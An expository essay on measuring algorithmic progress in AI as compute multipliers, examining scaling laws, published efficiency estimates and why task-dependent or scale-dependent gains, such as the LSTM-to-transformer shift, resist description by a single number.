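# Uniform compute multipliers and paradigm shifts that change which AI capabilities scale

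## How a better algorithm is counted as extra computing power

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) usually measure a better algorithm by the computing power it saves. If a new way of training matches the old way's results with a tenth of the computation, they record a multiplier of ten and from then on count each chip as ten. This works well for an advance that lets the same systems be trained with less computing, but it is much less clear that it works for a new design that makes AI far better at some tasks and barely better at others. Language models seem to be such a design, since they changed what computers could do with text far more than how they played games.

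In April 2026, for instance, Meta released Muse Spark, a model for which it said its engineers had spent nine months rebuilding the architecture, the optimisation and the training data. To test the new recipe, they fitted a curve to the results of a series of small models and compared how much computation the old and new recipes needed for the same performance. Meta claimed that the new recipe needed less than a tenth as much as the one behind Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model (Fortune, 2026). A forecaster estimating how much AI improved that month could therefore use a multiplier of a bit over ten, but its meaning depends on whether a saving found on small models holds for large ones, and on which kinds of performance Meta compared.

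### Training compute, scaling laws and paradigms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

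Models improve with training compute regularly enough for researchers to fit a curve. They call it a scaling law. It relates performance to training compute, or to the two quantities behind it, the size of the model and the amount of data. For language models the usual measure is the loss, which says how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a widely used version in 2022:

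L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, A and B are constants, and the exponents α and β determine how fast the rest of the loss falls as the model and the data grow. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. The exponents are well below one, so even a modest reduction in the loss takes a large increase in compute.

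Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described the same pattern in dollars in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He wrote that a model costing $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. A company can move along this curve by spending more, or shift the curve with an idea that makes training more efficient. People in the field call such ideas algorithmic progress.

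Amodei added that companies occasionally change what they scale, or add a new kind of scaling to training. Between 2020 and 2023 they mostly scaled pretraining, in which a model learns from ever larger amounts of internet text. In 2024 they also began to scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for chains of reasoning that lead to good answers. Performance rose sharply on mathematics, coding competitions and similar tasks with objectively measurable results.

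Amodei calls this "shifting the paradigm". Going by his usage, a paradigm can be defined as a family of AI systems that share a basic way of learning, such as pretraining on text, or self-play reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by playing against itself. The boundary is blurry, since adding a training stage could count as a new paradigm or as a refinement of the old one. The label matters little to forecasters, who mainly need to predict how the curves will change.

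### A curve moved to the left

Amodei's example of an efficiency gain is a "compute multiplier" of two. With it, a developer gets the 40% coding score for $5 million instead of $10 million, and the 60% score for $50 million instead of $100 million. On a graph of score against spending, with a logarithmic axis where each step to the right means ten times as much money, the new curve is the old one moved left by about 0.3 of a step. A developer who still spends $10 million gets a score of about 46% instead of 40%, because the new method does with $10 million what the old one did with $20 million. According to Amodei, companies put the whole saving back into training smarter systems.

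The compute-equivalent gain of a new algorithm is the factor by which training compute must rise for the old algorithm to match it on a stated measure. If an innovation halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, its gain is 2. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by a factor for the quality of the algorithms, relative to a reference date or algorithm. A training run of 10^25 FLOP with an algorithm ten times as efficient as the reference counts as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute.

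*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes the thought experiment behind that definition. Models from an earlier year are scaled up until they reach present capabilities, with more compute, the extra parameters and data that go with it, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The gain is how much more compute the old models would need than the new ones use.

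All this assumes that the two curves are parallel. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, draws the same picture in his 2026 survey *The least understood driver of AI progress*, but warns that this assumption makes it oversimplified. If the new curve is steeper than the old one, the horizontal distance between them grows with compute, so a forecaster who quotes a gain has to state the size of training run it applies to.

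### Measuring the gain on images

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, measured the gain directly. They started with AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the arithmetic each one needed to match that score. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less than AlexNet, a halving every 16 months. It used 22 times fewer passes through the training images and about half the arithmetic per pass. Over the same period, the original Moore's law trend would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient.

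"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" estimates that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. This figure multiplies a 300,000-fold increase in the compute those experiments used by a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, measured by the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance. The paper describes the estimate as more speculative than the rest of its content.

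The figure of 44 depends partly on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through its training data but had 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain to 30. The choice of accuracy target matters more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the pace Hernandez and Brown found could vary about tenfold between an easy accuracy threshold and a difficult one. An old design can reach an easy threshold with a little extra compute, so the newer design looks only slightly better. The old design might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to reach a difficult threshold, in which case the gain has no upper limit.

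Hernandez and Brown were aware of a related gap in their method. It can only start once some system has a capability, so it leaves out whatever made the capability possible. For the board game Go, they estimated that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing network, to the level of AlphaGo could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute or more. Some of these comparisons yield astronomical numbers without much meaning, and for those they recommend looking at the whole scaling curve. The gap makes it awkward to use the measure on a new paradigm, because a new paradigm is most interesting for what earlier systems could not do at all.

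### Inferring it for language models

Re-running every important language model of the past decade would cost far too much, so researchers infer the gain from published results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, assembled about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the loss on standard texts. They took Hoffmann's scaling law and replaced model size and data with "effective" versions that grow at a steady rate with the calendar year Y:

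N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

The fit estimates both how much the loss falls as models and data grow and how much it falls between models from different years with the same size and amount of data. Dividing the yearly improvement, β_year, by the scaling exponent gives the rate at which the required resources shrink. For data, with scaling exponent β, this rate is β_year/β. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months in the final conference version.

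They also estimate the gain from a single design, the transformer, which is the architecture behind today's language models. In their fit, it lowers the reducible part of the loss by 4.6%. Because loss falls so slowly as compute increases, that cut is equivalent to 7.2 times the compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). The gain is nearly the same for small and large runs, 6.6 times at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2 times at 10^25. But their equation almost guarantees this, because it gives the transformer the same percentage cut at every size. Experiments that train the transformer and its predecessor side by side find a gain that grows with scale.

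The most quoted figure from this work is a 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms, which comes from extrapolating the estimated rate of progress from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute rose about a million-fold over those years, so effective compute would have grown 22 billion-fold. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. They did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data, and they warn that the extrapolation ignores improvements whose value depends on the size of the training run.

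### Whitfill's objection

The equation above assumes that everyone in the same year uses the same algorithms. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) objects that this cannot be literally true, and that the resulting error does not average out, because laboratories test their algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much data and compute to commit.

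If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, some of the fall in loss that appears to come from more data actually comes from better algorithms. The estimate of β is then too large, so the estimated rate of progress, β_year/β, is too small. The estimated rate is too large if a laboratory with better algorithms uses less data because it can already release the leading model without more. Whitfill thinks either case is plausible.

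Whitfill's evidence for the direction of the bias is the gap between two estimates of β. It is around 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, but around 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. Taken at face value, this means that Ho and colleagues overstate the rate of progress about ninefold, and that the halving time is six years rather than eight months. Whitfill calls this weak evidence in *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, because the two estimates could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset.

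The simulation in Whitfill's note is better support for the general worry. He set true progress at 45% a year and ran a simplified version of the fit on artificial data. The fit gave 16.5% when data and algorithm quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact values depend on how much he let laboratories differ. To address the problem, he would prefer to run experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random.

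Another option is to estimate a separate effect for each developer, as *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) does. It finds that the progress shared by all developers amounts to about 7.5-fold across its sample, while the training compute of the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold. On these figures, most of the improvement at the frontier came from bigger training runs. Ho and colleagues reached the same conclusion, though they found a far larger role for algorithms.

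### How fast, then?

Ho, first author on the language-model paper, called Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his survey for Epoch AI. The error bars on the published estimates he collected span gains of about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Simpler methods have the same problem. One, which he calls "lines on a graph", tracks how the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls from model to model. With so few data points, the result can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute, which implies a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, per year.

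His own best guess is that efficiency improves around 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says his answer might change from day to day. The guess includes post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold a year would make the later model about a million times more efficient. This makes him uneasy, because the two are not that different as algorithms. He suspects that much of the measured gain comes from better data, and much of the rest from a few changes whose value grows with scale.

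In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have contributed perhaps a factor of 10 in total since 2018, excluding the transformer and the choice of good settings for it. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He attributes a factor of 6 of that 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware, 5 to learning algorithms, 2.5 to fitting the software to the machines and 8 to better data. These are guesses, and Byrnes says that he has never trained a large language model.

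He also suspects double counting in Amodei's figure of about 4x a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, which at first run at 40% of their capacity, down from 60% in the old set-up, and its engineers bring them back to 60%. The company may call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. A forecaster who has already counted the new chips and then multiplies by 1.5 counts part of them twice.

The price of running a trained model provides a different kind of evidence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the price of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, fell 3.22-fold a year among openly available models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The paper presents the estimate's agreement with the training-side rates as reassuring. Byrnes accepts the price trend but thinks most of it comes from distillation, in which developers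 train small models on the output of large ones, so the small models improve because the large ones do. If so, the price trend matches the training-side rates partly by coincidence.

Converted to a yearly factor, the estimates look like this:

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Guess: core learning algorithm since 2018, without the transformer | 1.3× |
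| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute for AlexNet-level accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Statistical fit to ImageNet classifiers | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical fit to language-model loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Price of running open models at a fixed score, adjusted for hardware | 3.2× |
| Amodei | Guess in early 2025 | 4× |
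| Epoch AI | Ho's guess in 2026, including post-training | 10× |

The rows measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. Even so, the spread is large. Over five years, a rate of 1.3 times a year compounds to a factor of less than 4, while 10 times a year compounds to a factor of 100,000.

### Why forecasters want a single number

With numbers this poor, the appeal of the method needs some explaining. A forecaster has three quite different trends to combine: hardware gets better, companies spend more on it, and researchers find better algorithms. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on AI takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy puts them in one line:

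effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Hardware, investment and algorithmic efficiency multiply together, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale, and a year of algorithmic research can be compared directly with a larger budget. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold each year and investment about 2.5-fold, which together increase physical compute roughly fourfold. Including algorithmic efficiency, it estimates that effective compute grows about 10-fold a year. At that rate, a capability thought to need 1,000 times today's effective compute would be expected in about three years.

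Davidson explicitly assumes in his framework that software progress "merely decreases the compute required" to build AI that can do essentially all cognitive work, and that improving and scaling current methods will produce such AI without a new paradigm.

A single multiplier also works only if the gain is the same at every amount of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats algorithms and training compute as interchangeable, which it says relies on "scale-free" progress. It lists this assumption as a weakness of the current data and calls for efficiency estimates at several scales.

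Counting a better algorithm as extra computing power also requires the gain to be the same on every task. Early figures gave reason to doubt this. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in machine translation over three years, but 44-fold for images over seven. They also found 8-fold for Go within a year and 5-fold for the video game Dota within two months, though each of these short-term gains came from one research group. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best scores that models reach for a given amount of pretraining compute, fitting the relation on earlier models and testing it on later ones. The relation held steady on four of six tasks, but the attainable score in mathematical reasoning kept rising. A uniform gain should have raised scores on all six, except where they were already close to the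 maximum.

Amodei concedes that the scaling curve is "a crude average" over models with different strengths. Some changes may not fit on the curve at all. Byrnes lists several that he does not think anyone can express as efficiency, including training on human feedback, long reasoning before an answer, and handling images as well as text. A text-only model cannot process a photograph, however much text its developers train it on, so adding vision has no finite compute-equivalent gain on a task with photographs.

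## When a single multiplier describes a new design exactly

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, algorithmic advances can enable qualitatively new capabilities as well as improve efficiency. A multiplier on training compute can describe new capabilities only if the old design would have gained the same combination of capabilities from more compute.

To make this exact, suppose researchers test a system on k tasks. Its capability profile is the list of its scores, before anyone combines them into one number. The scores depend on training compute C, so the profile is a list of functions:

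F(C) = (F₁(C), F₂(C), …, F_k(C))

Here F₁(C) is the score on the first task after C operations of training, F₂(C) the score on the second, and so on. Together, these scores make up the design's profile at C, which changes as C grows. A forecaster who gives a new design a multiplier of ten is claiming that it passes through the same profiles as the old one but reaches each with a tenth of the compute.

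### Four possible relations

We can sort the ways a new design relates to an old one into four types. These types are an illustration, not a finding, and a real design may combine several of them.

1. The gain is a uniform multiplier: F_new(C) = F_old(mC), with m fixed. If m is 10, the new design at 10^24 FLOP matches the old one at 10^25 on every task, and the same tenfold saving holds at every other size.
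2. The gain is scale-dependent but shared by all tasks: F_new(C) = F_old(m(C) × C). The multiplier might be 3 at 10^20 FLOP and 30 at 10^24. The new design still passes through the old profiles in the old order, but at a different speed.
3. The gain is task-dependent: each task i has its own multiplier mᵢ, so that F_new,i(C) = F_old,i(mᵢC).
4. The gain is undefined on some task, because the new design reaches a score there that the old one would not reach with any amount of compute.

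If a new design's compute gain differs between tasks, no older system has the same profile of scores. Suppose one did, and that scores always rise with compute. The older system would need m₁ times as much training compute as the new one to match its score on the first task, and m₂ times as much to match its score on the second. A system has only one amount of training compute, so m₁ and m₂ would have to be equal.

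A uniform multiplier lets forecasters treat algorithms and training compute as interchangeable, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* does. If the gain depends on scale but is the same for all tasks, a single amount of effective compute still determines the whole capability profile. But forecasters can't project algorithms and training compute separately and multiply the results, because the value of the algorithm depends on the size of the training run. If the gain varies by task, each task has its own amount of effective compute.

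There is some reason to expect near-uniform gains from ordinary engineering. Hernandez and Brown attributed most of the progress since AlexNet to techniques they considered relatively task-agnostic, such as better normalisation of the signals inside a network and shortcuts between its layers. But they thought the same techniques might bring only small gains on certain reasoning tasks.

Other improvements are narrow by design. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated compute-equivalent gains for techniques that developers apply after pretraining. They warn that a technique with a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not be as useful overall as five times the training compute. More pretraining tends to help with many tasks, while teaching a model to use a calculator mostly helps with arithmetic.

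### Matching on one task and comparing on another

To test whether a single multiplier describes a new design, researchers can pair a system of that design with a system of the old design that has the same score on one task, then compare the two on a different task. If all tasks share the same gain, even one that changes with compute, the two systems should score equally on every other task. If their scores differ by more than measurement error, no single multiplier describes the new design.

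Davidson and colleagues describe results that serve as a test of this kind. Minerva is Google's PaLM language model with further training on carefully cleaned scientific text. On MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, a Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat a PaLM with 540 billion. On GSM8k, a set of easier word problems, even the Minerva with 62 billion parameters did slightly worse than the same PaLM. The ranking therefore reverses between two kinds of mathematics, which are much closer to each other than language is to games.

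Researchers can run the test without knowing how much compute went into either system. This is useful because developers do not always publish compute figures, and Davidson and colleagues had to use rough estimates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The figures matter only for the next step, finding out whether a shared gain stays constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that one measurement would be enough if researchers already knew the gain was constant. Otherwise they have to measure it at many sizes.

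*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorts advances in roughly this way. It compares each new algorithm with its predecessor at a baseline amount of compute and again at a larger amount. An advance counts as compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at the baseline but helps a lot with more compute. The comparison separates constant gains from growing ones on whatever measure the researchers choose, but it can detect a task-dependent gain only if they repeat it on several tasks.

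A mismatch on one task is enough to reject a shared multiplier, but agreement on several tasks doesn't prove that one exists. Two systems that match on five reading tests may still differ at chess, and if both score 100%, the tests may be too easy to reveal a difference. The tester also has to decide what counts as part of the design. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, count everything except compute as part of the training algorithm. On that definition, a developer who adds a million chess games to the training text has a new design, even if the architecture is the same. To test the architecture alone, the tester has to train both systems on the same data.

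### An example with two tasks

In this invented example, the old design scores log₁₀(C) − 20 on language and log₁₀(C) − 22 on games, so every tenfold increase in compute adds one point to each score. The new design has a gain of 1,000 on language and no gain on games, so it scores log₁₀(C) − 17 on language and still scores log₁₀(C) − 22 on games.

At 10^24 FLOP, the old design scores 4 on language and 2 on games, while the new one scores 7 on language and 2 on games. The old design needs 10^27 FLOP to reach 7 on language, and with that much compute it would also score 5 on games. A forecaster who credits the new design with 1,000 times the effective compute would therefore predict 5 on games, but it scores 2. A forecaster who estimates the multiplier from games would get 1, because the two designs score the same there at equal compute, and would predict 4 on language instead of 7.

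At every level of compute, the old design is 2 points better at language than at games, and the new design is 5 points better, so no amount of compute gives the old design the profile (7, 2).

### The weights behind a single summary

It is tempting to take an average. The natural one for multipliers is the geometric mean, which averages the gains on a logarithmic scale. If language has weight w and games have weight 1 − w, the example gives

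m = 1,000^w × 1^(1 − w) = 10^(3w)

The gain is about 32 with equal weights, about 500 with 90% of the weight on language, and about 2 with 10% on language. Here the formula gives the factor by which the old design must increase its compute to match the new one's weighted average score. The table shows these matched systems.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Language | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
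| Old design | 10^24 | 4 | 2 |
| New design | 10^24 | 7 | 2 |
| Old design, matched on language | 10^27 | 7 | 5 |
| Old design, matched on the average with equal weights | 10^25.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Old design, matched on the average with 90% on language | 10^26.7 | 6.7 | 4.7 |

With equal weights, the forecast is 1.5 points too low on language and 1.5 points too high on games. Moving weight to language improves the language forecast but worsens the games forecast, so no choice of weights gets both right.

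The units of the scores also act as weights. Suppose someone rescales the language test so that each tenfold increase in compute adds two points instead of one. The new design's lead on language is now 6 points, which adds 3 to its average. A tenfold increase in the old design's compute raises its average by 1.5, so the old design needs 100 times as much compute to catch up. The equal-weight gain has risen from 32 to 100, though neither system has changed. Combining benchmarks into one score with a statistical method requires choosing both the weights and the units, even when the method's users never see the choice.

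Differences as large as those in the example occur in practice. For Minerva's extra training, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of 1,700 on MATH and 5 on GSM8k. When Minerva also generates many solutions and submits the most common answer, the estimates rise to 1.2 million and 6. They consider some of these figures implausibly high because they come from extending a straight line through a few data points. Comparing the two models directly shows only that the gain on MATH exceeds 67.

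Their estimated gains for Toolformer, a model with access to tools such as a calculator and a search engine, range from more than 20 on factual knowledge and mathematics to 1 on translation, even though its tools included a translator. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback, they estimate a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions and none on many standard language benchmarks. They point out that the large figure is flattering because it is based on human preference, which the training directly optimised.

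### The gain as a function of compute

For a single measure of performance, Gundlach and colleagues define the gain from a new algorithm as a function of compute, which allows it to vary. If A is the old algorithm and A′ the new one, the gain is the function f for which A′ with compute C/f(C) performs as well as A with compute C. A multiplier is the value of f at one chosen amount of compute. For example, if f(10^24) = 1,000, the new algorithm needs 10^21 FLOP to match the old one with 10^24.

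Davidson and colleagues instead state the gain at the amount of compute that the new algorithm uses. The two conventions agree when the gain is constant. In the example just given, Gundlach and colleagues would record the 1,000 as the gain at 10^24 FLOP, while Davidson and colleagues would record it as the gain at 10^21 FLOP. The multipliers in the four cases above follow Davidson and colleagues' convention. Checking which convention a source uses is worthwhile when the gain changes quickly with compute.

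The function need not rise steadily. One example comes from a change in how developers divide compute between the size of a model and the amount of its training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues recommended growing the model and the data equally. Gundlach and colleagues assume that Hoffmann's scaling law is correct, calculate the loss that a developer would get by following Kaplan's advice, and ask how much compute the better split would need for the same loss. The answer is a formula:

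f(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

This comes to about 2.6 for a run of 10^16 FLOP, 1.0 at 10^19, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. A laboratory that compared the two recipes at 10^19 FLOP would have found no difference and might have dropped the idea. The formula describes only loss, so it does not show whether the gain applies to all tasks. Kaplan's recipe produces a larger model trained on less text, which could match the other recipe's model on loss and still do better or worse on particular tasks.

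Gundlach and colleagues also looked for gains that stay constant. They changed one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute it needed to reach a fixed loss. A newer activation function (the operation each artificial neuron applies to its input) gave a 1.17-fold gain, a newer way of encoding word position gave a 1.44-fold gain, and better placement of the normalisation step gave a 1.87-fold gain. If these gains are constant, any target loss that both versions can reach would give the same result. In support of this, they found that transformers with and without a group of the newer components improve at nearly the same rate as compute grows.

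These components are the best candidates for uniform multipliers in this literature, but the evidence covers only part of the definition. The experiments suggest a constant gain across a range of compute, though the largest transformer in the scaling runs had 29 million parameters. The only measure was loss on web text, so the experiments did not test whether the gain is constant across tasks.

The individual gains also don't multiply as the word "multiplier" suggests. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold difference in efficiency, but the actual difference was 1.33-fold. They suspect that an old component does worse in a modern system than in the one it was designed for. So a measured gain applies to the two complete algorithms being compared, and the same component can have a different gain in another system.

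Whether a forecaster measures any progress can depend on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Measured against the LSTM, the standard language model before the transformer, the gain grows by about 63% a year because the transformer's advantage increases with compute. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the gain stays at 2, so its growth rate is zero. Gundlach and colleagues assume this constant, and Forethought cites later studies in which the gain also rises with compute. Even without that assumption, a forecaster who measures every new model against an old reference can record rapid algorithmic progress for years after researchers have stopped finding new algorithms.

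### When no amount of compute is enough

The function f is undefined where the old algorithm plateaus below the new one's performance. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as an edge case in which the old algorithm would, informally, need infinite compute, but it may be the most important case for a new paradigm.

A single multiplier cannot describe how the image classifier VGG-11 compares with the older AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown found that VGG-11, a network from 2014, ended up more accurate but took more compute to reach every level of accuracy that AlexNet reached. Up to AlexNet's final accuracy, VGG-11 therefore has a gain below 1, which makes it look like a step backwards. Above that accuracy the gain is undefined, because this AlexNet never gets there.

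Well before the old design reaches its limit, the gain starts to depend more on the old design than on the new one. This explains the tenfold spread in halving times that Erdil and Besiroglu found between easy and difficult accuracy targets on ImageNet. The compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, about a threefold gain per year. For 88%, close to the best results of the time, it halved every 0.67 months, or about a 250,000-fold gain per year. Davidson and colleagues likewise note that a very high gain from a single technique may only mean that more training compute barely helps with the task.

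The astronomical numbers that Hernandez and Brown warned about come from comparisons that go back to brute-force search, which tries every possibility. They see the size of these early gains as some support for the idea that algorithms often improve faster before a capability first appears than afterwards. They guess that new capabilities may account for a factor of 100 or more that their measurements leave out.

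An undefined gain can mean different things. The old design may have no means of doing the task, like the text-only model with a photograph. For this reason Davidson and colleagues give no gain for many of the programs that turn language models into agents, including one that runs chemistry experiments and one that plays the video game Minecraft. By contrast, brute-force search would work at Go in principle but would take an absurd amount of computation. Many other designs have never been trained at anything like the necessary size, so nobody knows whether they would have stopped improving. Researchers usually see only that the old design has never reached the score, and they have to argue about why.

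One way around the problem is to measure the rise in capability at a fixed amount of compute, rather than the fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes these two measures of algorithmic progress. The rise in capability has a value even when the compute saving does not, provided that the old design gets some score on the task, even zero. However, forecasters cannot multiply a gain in test points by the gains from better chips or larger budgets, so they lose the common unit that made compute-equivalent gains attractive.

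### When one number is close enough

A single multiplier is still useful when an advance's gains are similar across tasks. Suppose the gain is 8 on one task and 12.5 on another, and a forecaster uses 10 for both. Each figure is off by a factor of 1.25. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as *From AGI to ASI* estimates, that error shifts a forecast by about five weeks, far less than the uncertainty in any of the published rates of progress. In the earlier example of language and games, where the gains are 1,000 and 1, using 32 for both shifts each forecast by a year and a half, in opposite directions.

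A forecaster who cares about only one task can also use a single number safely, as long as the gain was measured on that task. The same is true for a fixed set of tasks with fixed weights, such as the work of one profession, if the forecast is about average performance across the set and not about the weakest task. If the gain changes with compute, it should be measured on runs close in size to the one being forecast. The gain given by the formula for the two ways of splitting compute more than doubles between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, so the runs may need to be well within one order of magnitude of that size.

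Uneven gains can also average out over many small advances. If each of 100 advances tripled efficiency on either language or games, chosen by coin toss, each task would typically get between 45 and 55 triplings, so one rate of progress would describe both fairly well. This only works if the advances are numerous and favour different tasks. A single large paradigm shift has no other advances to balance its uneven gains, and later improvements that build on it may keep favouring the same tasks.

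## Gains that grow with the amount of training compute

The best-studied gain that grows with training compute comes from the move around 2017 from the LSTM to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

### LSTMs and transformers

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token it updates a fixed-size memory, using learned gates that determine how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new token to add. A name at the start of a paragraph can affect a prediction at the end only if the memory retains it through every update in between.

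To predict the next token, a transformer compares the current token directly with all the earlier ones and combines information from those that matter most, rather than keeping such a running memory. This step is called self-attention. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so long texts take a lot of compute. But a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at the same time, whereas an LSTM has to process them one at a time.

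*Rethinking LLM Advancement* attributes the transformer's growing advantage to this parallel processing, which surely helps in practice by keeping thousands of chips busy. But parallel processing doesn't change the number of operations in a calculation, so it can't explain an advantage measured in FLOP. For that, the transformer has to learn more from each operation.

### Training both designs at several sizes

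Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain why individual algorithmic improvements looked far too small to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated. Besides the gains already described, a newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training) gave a 1.67-fold gain, and changes to the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

A small modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach the same loss. This gain is again smaller than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the gains from the individual changes. The 7.9 comes from lines fitted to many training runs, while individual training curves give 5.9. Multiplying 7.9 by other studies' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs (2), better data (3) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6) gives about 76, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

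They then tested whether the missing factor came from scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same web text, using 40 tokens per parameter, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. To try to make the comparison fair, they gave the LSTM one layer, because two did worse, and left out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Removing dropout cut the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

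To compare the designs, they subtracted 1.9 from every loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove. What remains is the excess loss. It fell along these lines as compute C increased:

transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

The scaling exponent is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times as much compute reduces their excess loss by about 19% and 14% respectively. This small difference compounds as compute grows. The table below comes from solving both equations for the compute needed to reach a given excess loss. Its last two rows are far beyond the scale of any training run in the study.

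| Excess loss | Transformer (FLOP) | LSTM (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 1.25 × 10^15 | 8.5 × 10^15 | 7 |
| 2.5 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 8.4 × 10^17 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 8.3 × 10^18 | 1.7 × 10^21 | about 200 |
| 0.76 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4.7 × 10^25 | about 3,600 |

For the first two rows, Gundlach and colleagues report 7.9 and 29. Rounding in the published exponents is enough to explain the difference.

The gain grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The lines cross near 10^13 FLOP, and below that the LSTM would be more efficient. This crossing is again outside the fitted range, but *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites earlier work in which LSTMs beat transformers at small scales.

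The transformer has an exponent of 0.089 when the four components from the previous section are reverted, which is close enough to 0.093 for Gundlach and colleagues to treat the components' gain as constant. But even this difference would roughly double the gain over the seven orders of magnitude between the first and last rows of the table. So a component can look like a uniform multiplier in small experiments even though its gain changes noticeably by the time a developer uses it in a large model.

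### Extending the lines to 2023

The largest part of the result is an extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute they take as typical of notable models in 2023, and combined them with estimates for changes they had not tested. The latest version of their paper gives this breakdown:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total on a log scale |
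|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes with a constant gain | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The two changes whose gains depend on scale account for 88% of the total.

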